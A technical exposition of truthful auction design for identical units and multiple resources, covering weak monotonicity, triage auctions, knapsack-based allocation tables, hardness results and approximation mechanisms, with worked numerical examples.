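Suppose two units are for sale and the auctioneer rounds all values down to whole numbers. Bidder A values one unit at 1.9 and two at 3.1, and B offers 1 for one unit. Giving A both units has a rounded total of 3 and splitting them has 1 + 1 = 2, so A gets both. Now suppose A's values were 2 and 3.9 instead. Both allocations would have a rounded total of 3, and if the auctioneer breaks ties in favour of splitting, A would get one unit. A's value for two units has gone up by 0.8 and its value for one by only 0.1, yet A has moved from two units to one. (If ties went the other way, a bid of 2 from B would produce the same result.)

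No payments can make this rule truthful. Truthfulness requires that A's report not change the prices it faces, p₁ for one unit and p₂ for two. In the first case A must prefer two units, so 3.1 − p₂ ≥ 1.9 − p₁, and the second unit can add at most 1.2 to the price. In the second case A must prefer one unit, so 2 − p₁ ≥ 3.9 − p₂, and the second unit must add at least 1.9, which contradicts the first case.

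The same subtraction gives a condition on every truthful auction. If a bidder's quantity changes from a to b when its valuation changes from v to v′, then

$$v'(b) - v(b) \;\ge\; v'(a) - v(a).$$

If a bidder changes its report while the other bids stay fixed, and a truthful rule then gives it a different quantity, its reported value for the new quantity must have risen at least as much as its reported value for the old one. This condition is called weak monotonicity. Nisan adds that any rule that satisfies it has payments that make the rule truthful.

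Weak monotonicity has helped little in designing auctions. Dobzinski and Nisan (2010) point out in *Multi-Unit Auctions* that it describes the auction from one bidder's point of view, which is too general to be of much use. According to *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025), designers still rely mainly on VCG-based mechanisms and take-it-or-leave-it prices when bidders have several private numbers.

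### Rich advertisements

Search advertising is a multiple-choice case in which a version of monotonicity does work. Aggarwal and colleagues study advertisers who bid per click and submit several versions of an advertisement, and call a rule monotone if raising a bid or submitting more versions never reduces an advertiser's expected clicks.

Let x(b, S) be the expected number of clicks for an advertiser who bids b per click and submits the set of versions S. The auctioneer charges

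$$p = b\,x(b,S) - \int_0^b x(t,S)\,dt.$$

An honest advertiser who values a click at v then earns a profit equal to the area under its click curve from 0 to v. Hiding a version cannot raise the curve anywhere, so it cannot increase this profit. Misstating v doesn't help either, because each extra click gained by overbidding costs more than v, and each click lost by underbidding would have cost less than v.

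This payment adds up a separate critical price for each additional click. Charging the same critical price for every click would not be truthful. Suppose an advertiser values a click at 4, and gets one click if it bids at least 1 and two clicks if it bids at least 3. The formula charges 1 + 3 = 4 for two clicks, for a profit of 4. Many real advertising auctions instead charge, for each click, the lowest bid that would have won the same number of clicks. Two clicks then cost 6, for a profit of 2, so the advertiser would do better to bid 2 and get one click for 1, for a profit of 3. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that with their allocation rule this pricing still achieves at least a sixth of the best welfare in any equilibrium in which advertisers know one another's bids, don't randomise their own and never bid above their values. If advertisers have only probabilistic beliefs about one another,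 the proven share falls to about a tenth.

Even the exact optimum can violate monotonicity in the set of versions. Suppose a page has three lines, and two advertisers each have a one-line version worth 1 and a two-line version worth 1.1. The best page shows one advertiser's short version and the other's long one. If the advertiser with the short version hides it, the best page shows its long version instead, and the advertiser gets more clicks. With VCG payments, the advertiser's profit stays the same, because the longer version costs 0.1 more. A truthful auction therefore doesn't have to be monotone in this sense unless it uses the click-curve payment.

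On the same page, no deterministic monotone rule can guarantee more than about half of the best welfare. To do better, the rule must show two advertisements, so one advertiser gets its short version. If that advertiser hides the short version, monotonicity forbids showing the long one, which gets more clicks. The rule can then show only the other advertiser, for a welfare of at most 1.1 when 2.1 is possible. This ratio approaches one half as the extra value of the longer version shrinks towards zero, so no deterministic monotone rule can guarantee more than half in general. Randomised monotone rules cannot guarantee more than 11/12 of the best welfare.

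Aggarwal and colleagues' own rule guarantees at least a third of the best welfare, on average over a random draw. The auctioneer sorts all versions by value per line and goes down the list, enlarging an advertiser's space whenever one of its versions needs more lines than it already has. The last advertiser gets whatever lines remain. Each advertiser then shows its best version that fits into its space. The auctioneer uses this page with probability 2/3 and otherwise shows only the most valuable single advertisement. If the page is worth G and that advertisement H, the average welfare is (2G + H)/3, and the proof shows that 2G + H is at least the best welfare.

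The rule is monotone because it sorts by value per line, rather than by value per extra line as the earlier greedy solver does. Suppose a page has four lines, A has versions worth 2 on one line and 3.5 on three, and B has one version worth 3 on three lines. Sorting by value per extra line puts B ahead of A's longer version, so A gets one line, but it could get three by hiding its short version. Sorting by value per line puts both of A's versions ahead of B, so A gets three lines without hiding anything. However, this reduces welfare from 5 to 3.5.

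On data from a large search engine, the rule averaged 97 per cent of the benchmark and never fell below 40 per cent. It also ran much faster than VCG.

The truthfulness proof assumes that the search engine knows the size and click rate of every version, that each advertiser has a single private value per click, and that an advertiser can hide versions but cannot submit ones it doesn't have. Advertising fits these assumptions well, but most other sales don't. For example, a buyer of bonds can list any quantity at any value, including quantities it has no use for.

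### Roberts' theorem and why it doesn't apply

Kevin Roberts proved a theorem in 1979 that would settle the general case if it covered auctions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states it for a finite set of at least three outcomes, on which participants may place any values. If every outcome can occur, the only truthful rules are affine maximisers, the versions of VCG with weights and bonuses. Nisan notes that the argument limiting VCG-based auctions to half of the best welfare extends easily to affine maximisers. So if the theorem applied to auctions with black-box valuations, no fast truthful deterministic auction could guarantee more than half of the best welfare.

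In an auction, however, a bidder's value depends only on its own units and never falls when it gets more of them. Roberts' theorem requires that participants could have arbitrary values, for example valuing the same two units at 5 if a rival gets three and at 50 if the rival gets one. With fewer possible valuations there are fewer possible lies, so more rules can be truthful. The scheme of Briest and colleagues is possible because single-minded bidders have very few possible valuations.

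In settings closer to the one Roberts assumed, truthfulness can greatly reduce the welfare that a fast rule can guarantee. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) constructs an extended version of the multi-unit auction that has a fast approximation scheme. However, every truthful deterministic rule for this auction with at least three possible outcomes is an affine maximiser, and as a result no fast rule of this kind can guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare.

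### Two bidders and no unsold units

Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan found that the ordinary auction is close enough to Roberts' setting when there are two bidders and the auctioneer always hands out all m units. Whatever one bidder doesn't get goes to the other, so each bidder's own quantity determines the whole outcome. They proved that any truthful deterministic auction of this kind needs at least m value queries to guarantee more than half of the best welfare.

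Nisan's version of the proof fixes bidder 2's value at 2 per unit and first shows that bidder 1 can receive any quantity a. For a between 1 and m − 1, this takes three steps.

1. Let both bidders value each unit at a tiny amount η. Give bidder 1 a bonus of 1 for having at least a units, and bidder 2 a bonus of 1 for having at least m − a. Only one division earns both bonuses, and every other division has about half its welfare or less, so the auction must give bidder 1 exactly a units.
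2. Raise bidder 1's value for every quantity from a upwards by a large amount, and its value for exactly a by a further η/2. The value of a units has now risen more than that of any other quantity, so by weak monotonicity bidder 1 still gets a.
3. Change bidder 2's value to 2 per unit. Bidder 1's values are so large that it must still get at least a units, so bidder 2 gets at most m − a. Bidder 2's value for m − a units has risen more than its value for any smaller quantity, so by weak monotonicity it cannot get fewer. Bidder 1 therefore gets exactly a.

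A simpler version of the argument covers 0 and m. In step 3, bidder 1's values rise with every unit, but it takes a units instead of a + 1, so the price of a + 1 units must be higher than the price of a units. Since this holds for every a, the prices rise strictly with quantity.

Suppose that bidder 1's value for each quantity a is exactly p_a − p₀, the extra price of getting a units instead of none. Every quantity then gives it the same profit. If the auctioneer doesn't ask for the value of one quantity, that value could be slightly higher, which would make the quantity the only one that maximizes bidder 1's profit, or slightly lower, in which case the quantity would no longer maximize it. The auctioneer therefore has to ask about all m quantities.

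Steps 2 and 3 rely on deducing one bidder's quantity from the other's, which is impossible if the auctioneer may leave units unsold.

### Triage auctions

Dobzinski and Nisan were surprised to find that requiring an auction to sell everything makes a difference. Their triage auctions for two bidders are truthful but are not affine maximisers, and they can come arbitrarily close to the best possible welfare.

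A triage auction changes VCG prices when the other bidder's valuation is extreme. With two units for sale and both thresholds at 0.9, bidder 2 faces these prices for one and two units.

| Bidder 1's values for one and two units | VCG prices | Triage prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 10 | 9.50 and 10 | 9 and 10 |
| 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| 9.5 and 10 | 0.50 and 10 | 1.06 and 10.56 |

If one unit is worth less than a tenth of the pair to bidder 1, bidder 2's price for a single unit drops to nine tenths of the pair's value to bidder 1. If one unit is worth more than nine tenths of the pair, both of bidder 2's prices rise by the same amount. Bidder 1's prices are calculated from bidder 2's values in the same way. Each bidder takes its most profitable quantity, so the auction is truthful. The hard part is showing that the bidders never take more units in total than are available.

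Suppose bidder 1 has the values in the last row, and bidder 2 values one unit at 0.8 and two at 0.9. Both prices are too high for bidder 2, who buys nothing. Bidder 1 faces prices of 0.10 and 0.90 and buys one unit. The other unit stays unsold, so welfare is 9.5, although 10.3 is possible. With thresholds of 0.9, welfare is always at least 90 per cent of the maximum.

Triage auctions are still slow when there are many units. Their prices are usually the VCG prices, so finding the most profitable quantities is as hard as before. Dobzinski and Nisan show that no fast, truthful auction can guarantee more than half of the best welfare if it is scalable. An auction is scalable if multiplying all values by the same number, as in a switch from dollars to cents, doesn't change who gets what. For two bidders and two units, the only scalable truthful auctions that guarantee more than half are triage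 auctions. With more units, any such auction must act as an affine maximiser whenever neither bidder values a single unit or gains anything from the second-to-last unit. Finding the best allocation is hard even for these valuations, so the auction can't be fast.

Most natural rules are scalable, but an auction with a reserve price of $100 per unit is not. Dobzinski and Nisan believe that their theorems hold without assuming scalability, but could not prove this even for two bidders and two units. The theorems in the journal version (Dobzinski and Nisan 2015) still require scalability.

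### The open question since 2014

In his 2014 survey, Nisan left open whether a deterministic, truthful, polynomial-time auction can guarantee more than half of the maximum welfare for arbitrary valuations. The question still appears to be open in late 2026, though researchers have developed a new method for approaching it.

Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, proves that if the bidders in a truthful auction exchange c bits, a bidder can face at most about 2^c different price lists. The basic argument uses a fooling set like the one in Nisan and Segal's proof. Dobzinski studies auctions of different items, but the argument also works for identical units.

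Suppose a bidder's valuation equals the price list it faces, so its profit is zero whatever it gets, and each bidder ends by sending one more bit to report whether its profit is positive. Then two different price lists must lead to different messages. If they led to the same messages, swapping the bidder's valuations between the two cases would not change the messages, and the last bit would still report no profit. But the lists differ in the price of some quantity, so in one of the swapped cases the bidder values that quantity above its price and must make a profit.

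One could therefore prove that no fast truthful auction guarantees more than half of the welfare by showing that every truthful auction with that guarantee, fast or slow, needs a huge number of price lists. An exact VCG auction for two bidders needs that many because bidder 2's price list determines bidder 1's entire valuation. Nobody has shown the same for all truthful auctions of identical units with that guarantee.

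*The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (2020) constructs a restricted family of valuations for identical units. For these valuations, the auctioneer can find the best allocation with a number of bits of communication proportional to log m, but every truthful auction that always finds it needs a number proportional to m. Truthfulness alone can therefore greatly increase the communication an auction needs, though the result covers only exact optimisation, not approximation.

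*Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) studies obvious strategy-proofness, a stronger requirement than truthfulness. In an obviously strategy-proof auction, the worst result a bidder can get by staying honest is at least as good as the best it can get by deviating, so bidders can see that lying doesn't help them. For single-minded bidders with private quantities, no such auction can guarantee more than 1/min(m, n) of the best welfare if honest bidders never lose money and the auctioneer never pays them. Selling the whole supply to the highest bidder achieves this guarantee.

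Progress has also been slow on auctions of different items, which are more widely studied. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, finds tight limits for deterministic auctions in which honesty must be the best choice even if the other bidders behave erratically during several rounds of messages. The usual definition of truthfulness for such auctions assumes that the others act as some honest bidder would. Qiu reports that no non-trivial limit is known under that definition for deterministic auctions with general valuations. For m different items, the best known deterministic truthful auctions guarantee about (log m)/m of the maximum welfare, while algorithms that ignore incentives guarantee about 1/√m.

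## Auctions of several resources at once

A customer who rents a virtual machine needs processor cores, memory and bandwidth together, and one of them without the others may be worth nothing. An auctioneer can still use a table to find the best allocation of several resources, but the table grows very quickly with the number of resources. The fast approximation schemes for a single resource don't work for two or more.

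### Why separate auctions fail

Suppose a cloud provider has one core and one gigabyte of memory to rent out. Customer A values the pair at 10 and either one alone at nothing. B wants only the core and values it at 6, and C wants only the memory and values it at 3. The best allocation gives both to A. In a single VCG auction for both resources, A pays 6 + 3 = 9 and makes a profit of 1.

If the provider runs two separate second-price auctions instead, A has no good way to bid:

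- If A bids its true value for each resource alone, which is zero, B and C win. Welfare is 9.
- If A splits its 10 equally, it loses the core to B's bid of 6 and wins the memory for 3. It can't use the memory, so it loses 3, and welfare is 6.
- If A bids 10 in both auctions, it wins both for 9. But if B and C had bid 9 and 8, A would have paid 17 for a pair worth 10.

Funaro and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, where a customer may be willing to pay a dollar for either an extra core or extra memory, but not two dollars for both. If it bids a dollar in each auction, it may win both and pay for one it doesn't need. Customers can avoid these risks only if they can state a value for each combination.

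### A knapsack with several limits

Kelly (2020), in *Offline Algorithms in Low-Frequency Trading*, describes an office building whose owner leases rooms and parking spaces. A firm might offer $18,000 for 3 rooms and 6 spaces, $26,000 for 4 rooms and 8 spaces, or $31,000 for 5 rooms and 12 spaces, and it can win at most one of these bundles. Each bid is again a class of items, but each item now has a weight for every resource. Kelly identifies this as the multidimensional multiple-choice knapsack problem.

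Let R be the number of resources, m_r the number of units of resource r, and q_ijr the number of those units in bidder i's option j. As before, z_ij is 1 if the auctioneer picks that option. The problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\,z_{ij}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_{ijr}\,z_{ij}\le m_r \ \text{ for every resource } r,\\
& \sum_{j} z_{ij}=1 \ \text{ for every bidder } i,\qquad z_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.
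\end{aligned}
$$

The problem differs from the single-resource version only in having R supply limits instead of one. The auctioneer can delete fewer options in advance, because one option dominates another only if it asks for no more of any resource. For example, a bid of 6 for one core and two gigabytes does not dominate a bid of 5 for two cores and one gigabyte, because it asks for more gigabytes.

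### A table over all combinations

The table needs one column for each combination of quantities. In the sale of one core and one gigabyte, after the auctioneer has added A, B and C, the entry is 0 for nothing, 6 for the core, 3 for the memory and 10 for both. The rule for adding a bidder is the same as for one resource, except that the auctioneer subtracts the quantity of each resource separately. The forward and backward tables for payments also work as before.

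Filling the table takes on the order of N·K steps, where N is the number of options in the bids and K = (m_1 + 1)(m_2 + 1)…(m_R + 1) is the number of combinations. The following figures assume 100 units of each resource, 1,000 options and a billion steps per second.

| Resources | Combinations | Time to fill the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 2 | 10,201 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | about 1 million | 1 second |
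| 4 | about 104 million | under 2 minutes |
| 5 | about 10.5 billion | about 3 hours |

For any fixed number of resources, this running time is pseudo-polynomial. It grows exponentially with R.

Two results suggest that this growth is unavoidable, but both depend on unproven hypotheses. Doron-Arad, Kulik and Manurangsi (2024), in *Fine Grained Lower Bounds for Multidimensional Knapsack*, showed that the exponent must grow almost in proportion to R if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds. Under ETH, solving logical formulas with three variables per clause takes exponential time. *Tight (S)ETH-based Lower Bounds for Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Bin Packing* (2026) derived a tighter limit from a stronger version of the hypothesis. However, Bringmann, Kulik and Węgrzycki (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack*, note that two AI companies announced in October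 2026 that they had refuted ETH. If ETH is false, so is the stronger version, and neither proof rules out a much faster exact method.

The auctioneer can save a lot of time if customers choose from a short menu of bundles. *Convolution and Knapsack in Higher Dimensions* (Grage and Jansen, 2024) gives an algorithm for single-minded bidders that takes on the order of R·(n + D·K) steps unless one supply is far larger than the others, where D is the number of different bundles. Among customers who want the same bundle, the auctioneer always serves the highest bids first, so it can add the whole group in one merge. With 10,000 customers and 39 types of virtual machine, it needs 39 merges instead of 10,000.

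### Why two resources rule out an FPTAS

With one resource, rounding the values gives an approximation scheme whose running time is polynomial in the length of the bids and in 1/ε. With two or more resources, no such scheme exists unless P = NP. *Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial AC Electric Power Allocation* (Chau, Elbassioni and Khonji, 2014) traces this to Equipartition, the NP-hard problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum and the same size. A construction that Bringmann and colleagues describe for a related problem can be adapted to show why.

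Suppose the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 must be split into two pairs that each add up to 11. Each number *a* has a bidder who wants 10 + *a* units of resource 1 and 10 − *a* units of resource 2. Any number larger than all four would work in place of 10.

| Number | Units of resource 1 | Units of resource 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 18 | 2 | 1 |

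The seller has 31 units of resource 1 and 9 units of resource 2, 40 in total. Every bidder wants 20 units in total, so at most two can win. If two win, their numbers must add up to at most 11 because of the limit on resource 1, and to at least 11 because of the limit on resource 2. Two bidders can therefore win exactly when the list splits as required. Here it splits into 3 and 8, and 5 and 6, and each pair adds up to 11.

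For a list of 2k numbers, the best welfare is k if the list splits and at most k − 1 if it doesn't, so an approximation with a relative error below 1/k would distinguish the two cases. An FPTAS would therefore solve Equipartition in polynomial time, because 1/ε would only have to be slightly larger than k.

Rounding the values doesn't help, because every value is already 1. With one resource, the auctioneer could handle bidders with equal values by serving the smallest requests first. The table indexed by value also fails, because it stores the fewest units needed to reach each total, and with two resources there may be many ways to reach a total, no one of which uses less of both resources than another.

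Krysta and colleagues instead attribute the absence of an FPTAS to the problem being strongly NP-hard for two or more goods. For a fixed number of goods, that can't be right unless P = NP, because the table gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm and strongly NP-hard problems don't have one. Their conclusion about the FPTAS is still correct.

An auctioneer can still approximate the best allocation in polynomial time for any fixed error. The classic method tries every small group of high-value winners and fills the remaining supply by allowing fractions of bids. At most R bidders receive a fraction, and the auctioneer drops them. Each dropped bid is worth no more than any bid in the group, so the loss is a small share of the total if the group is large enough. For n single-minded bidders, two resources and an error of 10 per cent, the previous best method of this kind took about n¹⁸ steps. Bringmann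 and colleagues reduced this to about n⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 bidders, that is 10¹⁰ steps instead of 10³⁶.

The exponent still rises as the error shrinks. Bringmann and colleagues prove that the exponent can't fall much further unless k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers on a list that add up to zero, has much faster algorithms. Neither method is designed to make honest bidding the best strategy.

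### Merging tables and discarding bad splits

VCG payments require the exact optimum. Funaro and colleagues compute it for bidders who state a value for every combination of quantities, by merging the bidders' tables as in the single-resource case. A plain merge tries every way of dividing each combination between the two tables. With four resources and 15 units of each, there are 65,536 combinations and about 342 million divisions. Funaro and colleagues estimate that each merge takes a few seconds, which can add up to an hour for a large auction.

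Their algorithm avoids most of these comparisons with two tests:

- **Is every unit useful?** If a bidder's last core adds nothing to its value, the auctioneer can take it away without loss, so the algorithm discards that combination.
- **Would moving a unit help?** If A would gain 3 from another core and B would lose only 1 by giving one up, that division can't be the best one. The algorithm skips any pair of combinations that fails this test for any resource.

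Neither test removes every best allocation, so the result stays exact. For a step bid, the test for useful units removes every entry except the listed options and winning nothing. A customer who needs exactly two cores and two gigabytes is left with two entries, however large the supply.

To apply the test for moving units without checking every pair of combinations, the algorithm stores the marginal values and quantities of one bidder's combinations in sorted search trees. For each of the other bidder's combinations, it retrieves only the stored combinations that might pass. Some of these are false matches, which the algorithm removes one by one.

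In the worst case, this saves nothing. If two customers' values rise in straight lines with the same slope, moving a unit between them never changes the total, so no division can be ruled out. The time for n bidders is then on the order of n·K², where K is the number of combinations (Funaro and colleagues' N). They argue that real valuations are rarely exact straight lines and that each lookup then returns only a few matches on average. The argument assumes that slopes are spread evenly over their range, so it is weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

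### Experiments with 256 customers

Funaro and colleagues tested the program on 30 simulated auctions with 256 customers each. In ten auctions, all valuations were concave. In another ten, values never fell as customers received more units but could have inflection points, and in the other ten, extra units sometimes reduced the value. They drew each customer's highest value from a distribution in which a fifth of customers hold four fifths of the total value, and kept it above the cost of a bundle that a real customer had rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

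Running on a single processor core, the program took less than two minutes to find the allocation and all the payments for three or four resources and more than 60,000 combinations. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of combinations, and the number of matches per lookup settled at a constant. The results agreed with those of a plain merge for two or more resources.

A two-minute run is fast enough for an auction every few minutes, but 60,000 combinations allow only about 15 units of each of four resources. On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, each unit of memory would have to be about 4 gigabytes. Doubling the number of units of each resource multiplies the number of combinations by about 16.

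The researchers also used the concave valuations to compare the combined auction with separate auctions for each resource. With two resources, separate auctions reduced welfare by more than 60 per cent on average, and the loss was larger with additional resources. Overall, the combined auction achieved 2.5 to 50 times as much welfare as separate auctions.

Two choices in the experiment make this gap large. Each customer's value for a bundle was the product of its values for the individual resources, so a customer without memory got nothing from its cores. Customers also split their budgets equally between the auctions, whatever the prices. Real customers would learn to bid more where competition was stronger, so separate auctions might do better in practice, though customers would still face the same risks as customer A.

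Kelly (2004), in *Generalized Knapsack Solvers for Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions*, presented a pseudo-polynomial solver for the multidimensional problem, 15 years before Funaro and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none existed. Its running time grows linearly with the number of bidders, the length of the bids and the number of units of each resource. If each bid lists all K combinations, Kelly's solver takes on the order of n·K² steps, as does the newer algorithm in the worst case. The new contributions of Funaro and colleagues are the tests that make typical merges much faster and the method for computing payments without a separate run for each winner.

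### Truthful auctions that slightly oversell

When the supplies are too large for an exact table, the auctioneer can round quantities instead of values. Krysta and colleagues do this for a fixed number of resources, with bidders who list several options. The auctioneer rounds each requested quantity of resource r down to a multiple of ε·m_r/n and then finds the optimal allocation for the rounded quantities.

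Suppose ten customers compete for 1,000 cores and 1,000 gigabytes, and ε is 5 per cent. The auctioneer rounds each requested quantity down to a multiple of 5 units, so there are 200 multiples of each resource and the table has 201² = 40,401 entries. One customer bids 20 for 504 cores and 400 gigabytes, and another bids 18 for 499 cores and 500 gigabytes. Together they want 1,003 cores, so only one should win. After rounding, they need 100 + 99 = 199 multiples of 5 cores, which is within the limit of 200. The auctioneer therefore accepts both, and the seller must supply three more cores than it has.

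Every allocation that fits within the supply also fits after rounding, so welfare is at least as high as the best possible without overselling. Each winner receives fewer than 5 units more than its rounded quantity, so the ten customers' total can exceed the supply by less than 50 units, or 5 per cent. When n/ε isn't a whole number, the excess can be slightly larger. The set of allowed allocations depends only on the supply, the number of bidders and ε, so VCG payments make honest bidding the best strategy.

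Krysta and colleagues suggest that a seller with ample stock could tolerate sales slightly above the announced supply. A provider with only 1,000 cores could announce a supply of 952, so that sales never exceed 1,000. But the welfare guarantee would be relative to the best allocation of 952 cores, and the auction would turn away a customer who needs all 1,000.

They also give truthful auctions that never oversell. For listed options, they extend the method in which up to t bidders receive exact quantities and the others receive whole bundles. The proof drops one bidder for each resource to make room for rounding, so the guaranteed share of the best welfare falls from 1 − 1/(t + 1) to 1 − R/(t + 1), where R is the number of resources. A 90 per cent guarantee needs t = 19 for two resources, compared with t = 9 for one. For arbitrary valuations, selling each resource in n² bundles guarantees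 1/(R + 1) of the best welfare, which is one third for two resources.

Chau and colleagues extend the bundle method to electricity. In an alternating-current grid, customers draw active and reactive power, and the square of total active power plus the square of total reactive power must stay below a fixed number. The possible totals therefore fill part of a disc instead of a rectangle. Chau and colleagues fix the largest requests and approximate the rest of the disc by a polygon, whose sides each act as a separate supply limit.

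Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) take a randomised approach in *A Truthful (1-ε)-Optimal Mechanism for On-demand Cloud Resource Provisioning*. Their mechanism makes small random changes to the bids and supply limits, solves the changed problem exactly, and then draws the final allocation from a lottery. They prove that honest bidding maximises a customer's expected profit, that expected welfare is at least 1 − ε times the maximum, and that the expected running time is polynomial.

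The Equipartition bids suggest a limit to this approach. If k bidders can win and ε is below 1/(2k), the average number of winners must be above k − ½, so all k must win together in at least half of the runs. If an auction's running time were also polynomial in 1/ε for every set of bids, a few runs would solve Equipartition quickly with high probability. Complexity theorists consider a fast randomized algorithm for Equipartition almost as unlikely as P = NP.

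### When every good is different

The table becomes impractical as the number of resources grows, even when the seller has only one unit of each. With m resources there are 2^m combinations, which is about a million for 20 resources and about 10³⁰ for 100.

When the number of goods isn't fixed, the problem is strongly NP-hard. Suppose there is one unit of each good and four bidders each value their bundle at 1. A wants good 1, B wants goods 1 and 2, C wants goods 2 and 3, and D wants good 3. A conflicts with B, B with C, and C with D, because each pair wants the same good. By adding one good for each conflicting pair, we can create any pattern of conflicts among any number of bidders. The auctioneer then has to find the largest group of bidders with no conflicts between them, which is the NP-hard maximum independent set problem. Every quantity and value is 1, so the difficulty doesn't come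 from large numbers.

The largest independent set is also hard to approximate. Krysta and colleagues use this to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best welfare, where m is the number of goods. With 100 goods, this is a tenth. Allowing the auctioneer to oversell by less than a factor of two doesn't help, because a single unit still can't go to two bidders.

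For single-minded bidders, a rule by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham achieves this share. The auctioneer ranks bids from highest to lowest by value divided by the square root of the number of goods requested, then goes through them in that order, accepting each bid that doesn't conflict with an earlier winner. The rule is monotone, so critical payments make it truthful.

The 1/√m guarantee follows from bounding the value of the bids that each winner blocks. A winner who asks for s goods at a value of v can block at most s bids from the best allocation, because each blocked bid contains a different one of those goods. A blocked bid for s′ goods ranks no higher than the winner's, so its value is at most v·√(s′/s). The blocked bids together contain at most m goods, so the sum of the square roots of their sizes is at most √(s·m), and their total value is at most v·√m.

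The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose one bidder offers 1 for a single good and another offers 9.9 for all 100 goods. The large bid scores 9.9/10 = 0.99 and the small bid scores 1, so the small bid wins and 99 goods stay unsold.
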